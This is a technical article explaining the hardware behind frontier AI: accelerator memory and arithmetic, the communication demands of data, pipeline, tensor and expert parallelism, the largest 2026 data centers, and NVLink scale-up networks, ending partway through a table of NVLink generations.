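# Hardware and interconnect for frontier AI, consumer devices, and who controls compute

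## What a large model asks of its hardware

In artificial intelligence, compute means computing capacity, and also the total number of arithmetic operations that a job uses. Most of that capacity comes from accelerators, which are chips for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first developed for graphics), Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centers and join them with an interconnect, the links and switches that carry data between them. Developers use these machines to train models and then run them for users.

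Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do a model's arithmetic, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Billions of phones and gaming PCs also have processors that can do this arithmetic, but frontier projects need specialized chips in data centers because of how models store numbers and move them around.

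### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model is a very large calculation whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. To write a reply, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

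Nearly all current language models are Transformers. Each layer has two main parts: an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In both, most of the computation is multiplying the token's list of numbers by large tables of parameters. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) says that the parameter count grows in proportion to the number of layers and roughly with the square of the list's length, so doubling the length makes the model about four times as large.

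A dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with its 405 billion parameters, uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in some layers with many alternative networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 100 experts and the router picks 4 for each token, the hardware computes with only those 4 but must store all 100, because the next token may go to any of them. The model's total parameters therefore largely determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, largely determine how much arithmetic that token requires.

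Recent open models have grown mostly along this route. Xu and colleagues list Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 1 trillion total parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish their models' sizes, and outside estimates vary widely. Estimates for OpenAI's older GPT-4 run from about 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion, depending on whether the estimator assumes a mixture of experts. Worked arithmetic about frontier hardware therefore tends to use Llama or DeepSeek.

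### Training a model and running it

Training sets the parameters. It begins with more or less random values and repeats one step a very large number of times.

1. In the forward pass, the hardware runs a batch of text through the model and compares the predicted next tokens with the real ones. The result is a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad.
2. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer back to the first and calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These numbers together are the gradient.
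3. In the optimizer update, a rule called the optimizer shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest rule is: new value = old value − (step size × gradient). Adam, a very common optimizer, also keeps two running averages of past gradients for each parameter and uses them to adjust the size of the shift.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, needs only the forward pass. *AI inference*, an explainer from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, distinguishes inference, which uses the model's weights, from training, which changes them.

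In a forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the approximation that Xu and colleagues use. For Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to 2.4 trillion operations per token in training and 0.8 trillion in use.

Training and inference differ even more in how much memory they need. Training has to hold the weights, the gradients, the optimizer's running averages, and the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Xu and colleagues' figures for Llama imply that training takes about eight times the memory of the weights alone, even without the activations. Inference needs the weights but nearly none of the rest. It adds a key-value cache, which stores attention results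 for earlier tokens so that the hardware need not recalculate them for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users, and it can become large enough to be the main limit on a server.

Training and running a model also differ in how much the chips must communicate. Two copies of a finished model can answer two users without exchanging any data, but two copies that train together on different batches must combine their gradients, or they become two different models.

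### What a chip and its links supply

Four quantities matter, and a buyer can get plenty of one with little of another.

Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of a decimal. Chips can calculate faster when they store numbers less precisely, using fewer bits (0s and 1s) for each. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits per value roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room to go further.

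Memory capacity is how much data the chip can hold in its attached memory. It is measured in bytes, which are eight bits each, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 405 GB at 8 bits, and about 203 GB at 4 bits. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, in bytes per second. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor and is the most expensive component of the package. A few designs, such as Groq's and Cerebras's, build the memory into the processor instead. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Groq's chip, which has no high-bandwidth memory, at 150 terabytes (150,000 gigabytes)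 per second.

Links between chips have their own bandwidth, and also a latency, which is the delay before even the smallest message arrives. Suppose a link carries 50 GB per second with a latency of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A 50-kilobyte message takes 1 microsecond to send and 10 to travel, so doubling the bandwidth only cuts the total from 11 microseconds to 10.5. Transfer time depends mostly on latency when messages are small and frequent, and on bandwidth when they are large.

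Link speeds also cause the most confusion between bits and bytes, because network makers count in bits and memory makers in bytes. The reference notes *Hardware Assumptions and Units* describe a standard server of eight H100s, in which the chips connect to one another over Nvidia's NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and to other servers over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a type of data-center network. A byte is eight bits, so 400 gigabits per second is 50 gigabytes per second. The NVLink figure combines both directions and the InfiniBand figure counts only one, so the fair comparison is 450 gigabytes per second against 50. Sending Llama's 810 GB of weights over one such InfiniBand link would take about 16 seconds, but someone who misread gigabits as gigabytes would expect about 2.

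Speed and memory are only loosely correlated across accelerators on the market. The first two columns of figures come from Xu and colleagues, and the last is each accelerator's speed divided by that of the H100.

| Accelerator | Memory (GB) | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 989 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 989 | 1.0 |
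| AMD MI300X | 192 | 1,307 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v5p | 102 | 459 | 0.5 |
| Google TPU v6e | 34 | 918 | 0.9 |
| Google TPU7x | 206 | 2,307 | 2.3 |

Google's v6e has twice the speed of its v5p and a third of the memory.

### How a fast chip ends up idle

A hypothetical accelerator performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and has 100 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 2,000 GB per second. It runs a dense model of 50 billion parameters to generate text for a single user. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up 50 GB.

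To produce one token the chip must read every weight once:

50 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 25 milliseconds.

The arithmetic is two operations per parameter, 100 billion in all:

100 billion ÷ 1,000 trillion per second = 0.1 milliseconds.

So the arithmetic units work for only 0.1 milliseconds out of every 25. The user gets 40 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would leave that rate unchanged, while doubling its memory bandwidth would raise it to 80. *One More Time*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, says that adding arithmetic units to any kind of chip takes more silicon and raises the cost, but doesn't necessarily increase output.

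Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because each weight read from memory can be used for all of their tokens. With 250 users, the arithmetic takes 25 milliseconds, as long as reading the weights, so the memory and the arithmetic units both stay busy. This leaves out the key-value cache, which adds reading for every user. A home computer with one user can't spread its reads across many users this way.

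A model with 150 billion parameters doesn't fit in 100 GB, so the operator splits it over two chips, each of which calculates half of every layer. Each chip takes 37.5 milliseconds to read its 75 GB. The chips also have to stop and combine their partial results, say 200 times per token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, this adds only 2 milliseconds. If each takes 10 milliseconds, which is typical of an internet connection, it adds 2 seconds, so the chips are idle about 98 percent of the time and improving them would help little.

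### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Anyone who wants to compare the holdings of two companies, or two countries, has to add up chips of many kinds. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, defines it as follows:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100).

The count covers "dense" operations, meaning that it excludes the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros. This sense of "dense" is unrelated to dense models. Google's TPU7x performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is the same at 16 bits, as the table above shows, and the choice of format usually makes little difference. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and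 8 bits because that format is now common.

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and the idle chip above shows why. The unit counts only arithmetic. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes its larger memory as the main reason the H200 exists. The unit also ignores the links between chips, so ten thousand H100s in one building count the same as ten thousand in separate buildings.

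Leaving out memory and communication between chips can substantially change the measured trend. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that covers both, as well as arithmetic. Applying it to sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long chains of steps, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain a reasonable way to compare how much computing power different owners have at one date, but they are a poor guide to how many users a fleet can serve and close to useless for telling whether a scattered set of chips could train a large model.

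### From two graphics cards to a scarce resource

The gap between frontier and home hardware is recent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that beat the runner-up in a well-known contest by more than ten percentage points and helped start the current era of AI. They used two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each that a student could buy in a shop. Even then, memory capacity ran out first. The network did not fit on one card, so they split it across two and passed data between them.

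Nobody can do that for a frontier model now. Nvidia's chief executive has said the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, not including the servers, network, building and power supply.

What the hardware must do and who decides how such an expensive resource is used are separate questions. Calculation and measurement can settle most of the first. The second depends on contracts and law as well as ownership. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), while much of what Google owns is not available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products. The physical question comes first because, if ordinary computers could do the work of a data center,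 it would matter much less who owned the data centers.

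## How many chips a training run needs, and what they send each other

A training run needs enough chips to store everything that training keeps in memory, and enough to finish in a reasonable time, so the minimum is the larger of these two numbers. Xu and colleagues calculate both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published its size, the number of training tokens and the hardware used, which most frontier developers now keep secret.

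### Memory and arithmetic

Training with Adam typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient. Four more hold a more precise "master" copy of the weight, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number at all. The last eight hold Adam's two running averages. The minimum for memory is then:

chips = parameters × 16 bytes ÷ usable memory per chip.

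Llama's 405 billion parameters need 6,480 GB of memory. Software can't fill all of an H100's 80 GB, so Xu and colleagues assume 80 percent is usable, or 64 GB. Dividing 6,480 by 64 and rounding up gives 102 chips. Activations would raise the chip count somewhat.

The minimum for arithmetic uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

chips = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (sustained operations per second per chip × seconds available).

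Training Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens took Meta about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Xu and colleagues assume that an H100 sustains about 396 trillion operations per second, 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. At that speed, Meta would need about 18,500 H100s to finish in 60 days (5.2 million seconds).

A single H100 would take about 3,000 years to finish the training run, and the 102 needed to hold the training state would take 30. The size of a training cluster therefore depends mostly on the deadline, while memory mainly affects how engineers arrange the work inside it.

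Meta reports using more than 16,000 H100s, close to the calculated number. This supports only the rough scale of the estimate, because the 40 percent figure is an assumption. At 30 percent, the same job would need about 24,600 chips.

Other accelerators give quite different pairs of numbers for the same model:

| Accelerator | Chips to hold Llama's training state | Chips to finish in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
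| Nvidia H100 | 102 | 18,478 |
| Nvidia B200 | 45 | 8,125 |
| AMD MI355X | 29 | 7,265 |
| Google TPU v6e | 236 | 19,915 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 64 | 23,438 |

Xu and colleagues apply the same 40 percent to every chip. In practice the percentage varies with the chip, the software and the network, so the last column is more a comparison of peak speeds than a forecast.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the two minimums are much closer together, because memory depends on total parameters and arithmetic on active ones. The training state of a model with 1 trillion total and 40 billion active parameters would fill 250 H100s, two and a half times as many as Llama's. But about 1,800 H100s could train it on the same 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days, a tenth as many as Llama would need.

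### The largest runs and sites in 2026

Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, or 13 times Llama's total. On the assumptions above, it would take one H100 about 40,000 years, or 160,000 H100s about three months. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers seldom publish enough to make an estimate possible. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

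Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs rather than more chips. Runs can't get longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to accept slower growth, build clusters faster or spread a run over several clusters.

The largest sites now hold far more compute than Grok 4's training needed. These are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026, with the electrical power available to the computing hardware:

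| Site | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) draws on a SpaceX securities filing that lists about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and at least 330,000 of the newer GB300. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted these roughly 440,000 physical chips as 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each.

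Chip counts go out of date quickly. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, by Epoch AI's count. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the estimates, Abilene doubles from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents between late October and November 1, 2026.

The power estimates are also approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates for Meta Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta differ by only about 6 percent, so either site could be the larger.

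A training run may use only part of a site's compute. Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and several companies may share the chips. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. A run can also need more compute than its site has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published when the database launched, projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any site has now.

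If a single run could use all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would repeat Llama's training in about 18 hours. If arithmetic were the only constraint, training time would keep falling in proportion to the number of chips, and a million chips would finish a thousand times faster than a thousand. But chips also have to exchange results, which takes time.

### Data parallelism

Engineers use four main kinds of parallelism, which are ways of dividing a model's work among chips. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch of text. The copies must combine their gradients once per training step, before they update their parameters.

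Chips do this with an all-reduce, one of a family of exchanges called collectives, in which every chip in a group takes part. Each chip starts with its own tensor (a block of numbers, here the gradient) and ends with the sum of all the chips' tensors. The ring all-reduce avoids the growth in traffic that would come with each added chip if every chip sent its whole gradient to every other.

1. The n chips form a ring, and each one cuts its tensor into n pieces.
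2. In each round, every chip sends one piece to the next chip in the ring, which adds it to its own version of that piece. After n − 1 rounds, each chip holds one piece that contains everyone's contributions.
3. The finished pieces then travel around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them.

Each round moves one n-th of the tensor, so over the whole operation each chip sends:

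volume = 2(n − 1)/n × size of the tensor.

Each chip sends 1.5 times the tensor's size with 4 chips, 1.75 times with 8, and almost exactly twice with thousands, so adding chips to a large group hardly changes how much each one sends.

If the chips do the adding themselves, no method can send less data than the ring. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose n chips each hold one number and all of them need the sum. At least n − 1 messages must pass before any chip can have the sum, and the other n − 1 chips then each need at least one more message to get it. That makes at least 2(n − 1) messages, the same number as the ring uses. Some network switches can do the adding on the way, which cuts what the chips must send and receive by about half.

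The number of rounds does grow with the size of the ring, and each round adds the latency of a link. Xu and colleagues use a simple model of the total:

time = rounds × latency + volume ÷ bandwidth.

A ring of 16,000 chips would need about 32,000 rounds. At 10 microseconds each, latency alone would take a third of a second. Large clusters therefore combine gradients in levels. Chips that share a fast network first add up their gradients, the groups then exchange these sums over the slower network, and each group distributes the result among its members.

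Data parallelism in its plainest form doesn't help the model fit, because each copy stores all 16 bytes per parameter. But halfway through the ring, each chip holds the finished gradient for just one piece of the model. It can update that piece's parameters and send them around the ring instead of the gradients. Each chip then needs Adam's averages only for its own piece, and the traffic stays the same.

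### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. With 16 stages, the first group of chips holds the first sixteenth of the layers, the next group holds the next sixteenth, and so on. A stage sends its activations to the next one during the forward pass and receives the corresponding gradients back during the backward pass.

Neighboring stages send data directly to each other, with no sum to compute. The Size of each transfer depends on the number of tokens and the length of each token's list of numbers. In Llama the list has 16,384 entries of two bytes each, so 8,192 tokens take 268 megabytes (MB) at each boundary between stages.

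Waiting is the bigger cost. If the whole batch moved through 16 stages in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment and chips would be idle 94 percent of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first stage can start on the next one while the second stage works on the last. Some idle time remains at the start and the end, when the pipeline is filling or emptying. Engineers call it the bubble:

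idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + microbatches).

With 16 stages, the chips are idle 48 percent of the time with 16 microbatches and 19 percent with 64. Using more microbatches makes each one smaller unless the batch grows too. Each chip also has to read its weights from memory again for every microbatch.

Interleaving is one way around this trade-off. Each stage holds several separate blocks of layers, and every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. Four passes shrink the bubble as much as four times as many microbatches would, so with 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the stages are again idle 19 percent of the time. However, four passes also require about four times as many transfers between stages.

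A schedule from 2024 removes the bubble altogether. In the backward pass, earlier stages need only the gradients of the activations, so a stage can calculate the gradients of the weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. For 16 stages, the schedule needs at least 31 microbatches and roughly twice the memory of interleaving. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this negligible in a large cluster, where memory is plentiful.

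### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's tables of parameters across a group of chips, which all work on the same tokens at once. Suppose one output number is the sum of 16,384 products and eight chips share the work. Each chip computes 2,048 of the products and adds them up. The chips must then combine their partial sums with an all-reduce, in the middle of the layer's calculation, to get the output number.

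Engineers usually arrange the slices so that this happens four times per layer, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass for each of the attention module and the feed-forward network. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the traffic in training runs that combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of the traffic volume for three models with 39 to 145 billion parameters.

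Xu and colleagues work out what one of these exchanges demands. Eight chips process 8,192 tokens of text through Llama:

8,192 tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes = 268 MB.

This is the tensor that the chips have to sum. In a ring of eight, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount:

2 × 7/8 × 268 MB = 470 MB.

Each chip must send 235 GB per second to finish the exchange in 2 milliseconds, or 470 GB per second to finish it in 1 millisecond. This range of times is assumed, but it's reasonable compared with the time the chips spend computing. Each of Llama's 126 layers has about 3.2 billion parameters. In the forward pass, eight H100s at peak speed need about 7 milliseconds to run the 8,192 tokens through one layer, which requires two exchanges.

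The H100's link within a server carries 450 GB per second in each direction and completes the two exchanges in about 2 milliseconds. The link between servers, at 50 GB per second, would take 19 milliseconds, leaving the eight chips idle nearly three quarters of the time.

Engineers keep each tensor-parallel group within a scale-up network, the fastest interconnect, which joins a limited number of accelerators. A slower but larger scale-out network connects many of these groups. Bandwidth matters most in training because the exchanges are large, while generating an answer involves many tiny exchanges, so latency matters most.

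### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can put different experts on different chips. Each token's list of numbers must then be sent to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results must be sent back. Each of these two steps is an all-to-all exchange, because any chip may need to send data to any other. Li and colleagues count four such exchanges for each expert layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

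DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has 256 such experts per layer and picks eight for every token. Each token's list has 7,168 numbers. Xu and colleagues suppose that one chip sends out 512 tokens and that all the chosen experts are on other chips:

512 tokens × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 58.7 MB.

Each chip receives about as much data as it sends, for a total of 117 MB. If this exchange can take 0.5 to 1 millisecond, each chip needs 117 to 235 GB per second of bandwidth. A group of 64 chips needs 7.5 to 15 TB per second in total.

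The estimate is somewhat high because it assumes that every expert is elsewhere. But a simple average can also be too low, because the router sends tokens to different experts depending on the text. If many tokens in a batch need the same expert, one chip's link is overloaded while others carry little traffic. Training usually includes a correction that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, and Li and colleagues find that the traffic becomes more uniform as training goes on.

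DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100. It used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. It avoided some of the traffic that would overload the link between servers by not using tensor parallelism, but the expert traffic still had to cross that slower link.

### One training step, added up

Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. For Llama, Meta used groups of eight chips for tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupied 8 × 16 = 128 chips, slightly more than the 102 that memory requires. Xu and colleagues add data parallelism, with 145 copies on 18,560 chips, to reach the roughly 18,500 chips needed to meet the 60-day deadline.

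We can use this layout to estimate how much data one H100 sends in a training step, assuming each copy of the model processes 16 microbatches of 8,192 tokens. A chip takes part in about eight layers, so it performs 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 tensor-parallel exchanges of 470 MB each. It holds about 3.2 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 6.3 GB, and it sends nearly twice that much in the all-reduce. The pipeline figure leaves out interleaving.

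| Kind of parallelism | Exchanges per step | Data sent per chip | Time at 450 GB/s | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 512 | 240 GB | 0.5 s | 4.8 s |
| Pipeline | 32 | 9 GB | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |
| Data | 1 | 13 GB | 0.03 s | 0.25 s |

At 40 percent of peak speed, the whole step takes about 6 seconds. Moving the tensor-parallel traffic onto the slow network would add more than 4 seconds, while moving the data-parallel traffic there would add about a quarter of a second at most. Even with four interleaved passes, the pipeline would send only about 35 GB.

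These totals are why large clusters usually keep tensor parallelism inside the fast network and run pipeline and data parallelism across the slow one. Data parallelism is also the part someone could hope to spread to a distant building. Copies of the model that train on different text exchange a few gigabytes per chip every few seconds, and they have to finish an exchange only once per step, while chips that share a layer have to do so hundreds of times.

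### Hiding communication behind computation

An exchange doesn't delay a chip if the chip has enough work that doesn't depend on the result to keep it busy until the exchange finishes.

Data parallelism usually meets both conditions. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the chips can begin summing that layer's gradients while they calculate the gradients for earlier layers. They may have to wait only at the end of the exchange, for the gradients of the earliest layers. Pipeline transfers can also overlap with computation, because a stage can work on one microbatch while it sends another.

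Tensor parallelism rarely offers this chance. The next calculation in the layer needs the sum, so the chips typically wait for it. Li and colleagues recorded the traffic of one GPU during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model and found that it alternated regularly between sending and computing, which is consistent with this waiting. Expert parallelism has a similar problem because a layer can't finish until its tokens come back from their experts. Engineers can sometimes give the chips a different microbatch to work on in the meantime.

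Even with such measures, communication can take a large part of the total time. Li and colleagues report data from a partner company that trained five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication's share of training time peaked at 20, 27, 43, 53 and 55 percent for the five models. The company didn't allow them to name the models, so these shares may not hold for frontier language models. But the runs were production jobs, and small by frontier standards.

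Choosing a better layout can recover part of this time. The same researchers wrote a program that predicts how long communication will take for each way of dividing the work, then picks the best one. It trained models up to 36 percent faster than Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, on the same hardware.

### How far adding chips can go

Adding chips eventually stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model of three-month training runs on H100s and used a simulator to search for the best mix of all the kinds of parallelism. In their model, the chips stay busy in runs of up to about 10²⁸ operations, 20 times Grok 4's total. In larger runs, they spend more and more time waiting for data, and past about 10³¹ operations, no mix finishes the run in three months.

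A larger run with the same deadline needs proportionally more chips, so each chip gets a smaller part of every calculation, and small parts are inefficient. At 8 bits, an H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To stay busy, it must multiply blocks of numbers measuring about 900 by 900 or more. If engineers split Llama's lists of 16,384 numbers among eight chips, each gets 2,048, which is enough, but if they split them among 64, each gets 256 and has to wait for memory no matter how large the block's other dimensions are.

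Traffic between chips also grows, although splitting the work in several ways at once limits it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the best mix of these methods for training a dense model of fixed size on a very large cluster, considering only bandwidth. With 16 times as many chips, the developer should double the number of model copies and pipeline stages and make the tensor-parallel groups four times as large. Since tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, the fast network must connect more chips as clusters grow.

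Developers can keep each chip's part large by putting more text in each batch. But a bigger batch helps only up to a point. The gradient is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is accurate enough, further text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

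improvement per step = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

The noise scale is the batch size at which a step achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. A batch three times as large achieves 75 percent, and a batch nine times as large achieves 90 percent. Going from three to nine times the noise scale triples the compute per step for a fifth more progress. The noise scale rises as the model improves, so developers can use larger batches later in a run. How far it will rise for future models is uncertain, and the limit of 10²⁸ depends heavily on it.

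Latency sets the final limit, because some of the work has to happen in sequence however many chips there are. A chip can't start on a layer until the previous layer is finished, and a step can't begin until the last one ends. If a model has 1,000 layers and each needs at least 100 microseconds for its exchanges and other fixed delays, every step takes at least a tenth of a second, and a three-month run has time for at most 78 million steps. Because useful batch size is also limited, this caps how much text the run can process.

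The largest sites of 2026 are already close to the lower of the two limits. A three-month run using all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁸ under the same assumptions. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's total, it would reach 10²⁸ operations in just under two years.

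Training could still grow past 10²⁸, because that limit applies to H100s with ordinary links between servers. With specialized fast links, which were already on sale in 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit rises to about 10³⁰. The newer chips at Colossus 2 are also individually faster, so a run of a given size needs fewer of them.

The model is optimistic in some respects. It leaves out part of the attention calculation, assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, and assumes that chips never read data from memory more often than necessary. For each of these reasons, a real cluster would reach its limits sooner. But its assumptions about batch size and the shape of AI models could turn out to be too strict. AI models with fewer, wider layers would have less work that must be done in sequence and more that can be split among chips.

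Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better interconnects to make the largest feasible training run at most 100 times larger. A larger increase would require changes to the training method, such as much larger batches or wider, shallower models. Their calculation assumes that all copies of the model combine their gradients at every step, which low-communication methods such as DiLoCo don't do.

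## The networks that connect accelerators

Meta's layout for Llama works because eight H100s in one server can exchange data nine times as fast as H100s in different servers. An AI cluster contains three kinds of network, and Xu and colleagues give rough ranges for each:

| Network | Reach | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip | One chip, package or board | Up to tens of terabytes per second in total | A few to tens of nanoseconds |
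| Scale-up | A server, a rack or several racks | Hundreds of gigabytes per second per accelerator | A few to tens of microseconds for a whole collective |
| Scale-out | A building or more | Up to 100 GB per second per adapter port, which several accelerators may share | Varies with distance and congestion |

On-chip networks are fast because the distances are tiny, but a package or a circuit board has room for only so many wires.

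A scale-up network can join more chips than a scale-out network, so the number of chips doesn't distinguish the two. Google's scale-up network joins as many as 9,216 TPUs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster whose scale-out network joins 800 H100s.

Xu and colleagues define scale-up by what a particular model needs. The network must reach enough accelerators, give each one enough bandwidth, and finish each collective quickly enough, even when the network is busy. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta runs on 16 H100s at 16 bits per parameter. Reading a long prompt needs the same 235 to 470 GB per second per chip as the training example above. Writing the answer sets the latency limit. Each of Llama's 126 layers needs two tensor-parallel exchanges, so each token needs 252 in a row. If users should get a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and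 communication may take a tenth of that time, each exchange has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds.

A server of eight H100s has enough bandwidth for tensor parallelism but only half the chips the model needs. Meta therefore uses tensor parallelism inside each of two servers and passes activations between them as a two-stage pipeline. One server would be enough for a model half the size.

### NVLink and its switches

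The simplest scale-up network is a full mesh, in which every chip has a direct link to every other. AMD connects eight MI300X accelerators this way, with seven links per chip and 28 in total. A mesh of 72 chips would need 71 links per chip and 2,556 in total. A mesh also handles uneven traffic badly, because when one of AMD's chips has a lot of data to send to another, the direct link between them offers only a seventh of the chip's total bandwidth.

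Nvidia's NVLink also began with direct links. In the first DGX-1 server, from 2016, each of the eight GPUs was linked to only some of the others, and pairs without a link had to use PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside ordinary computers. Nvidia later added NVSwitch, a switch chip that forwards data from any GPU to any other.

The rack-sized system for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the NVL72, holds 18 trays of four GPUs and nine trays of two switch chips, according to slides from Nvidia (2025). Each GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip, and each link carries 100 GB per second, counting both directions:

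bandwidth per GPU = 18 links × 100 GB per second = 1,800 GB per second

bandwidth per switch chip = 72 GPUs × 100 GB per second = 7,200 GB per second.

Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch and can spread a large transfer over all 18 links at once. The links are copper, which is practical only over short distances. Programs can also read and write another GPU's memory directly, which avoids much of the work of packing data into messages and unpacking it.

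NVLink 6, the newest generation on the market in late 2026, doubles the number of links per GPU. Nvidia uses it in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with four switch chips in each tray, 36 in total, and about 5,000 cables. The switches can also perform the additions in an all-reduce. The NVL72 brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

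| NVLink generation | Year | GPU | GB per second per GPU, both directions | GPUs in one Nvidia server or rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | P100 | 160 | 8 |
| 2 | 2017 | V100 | 300 | 16 |
| 3 | 2020 | A100 | 600 | 8 |
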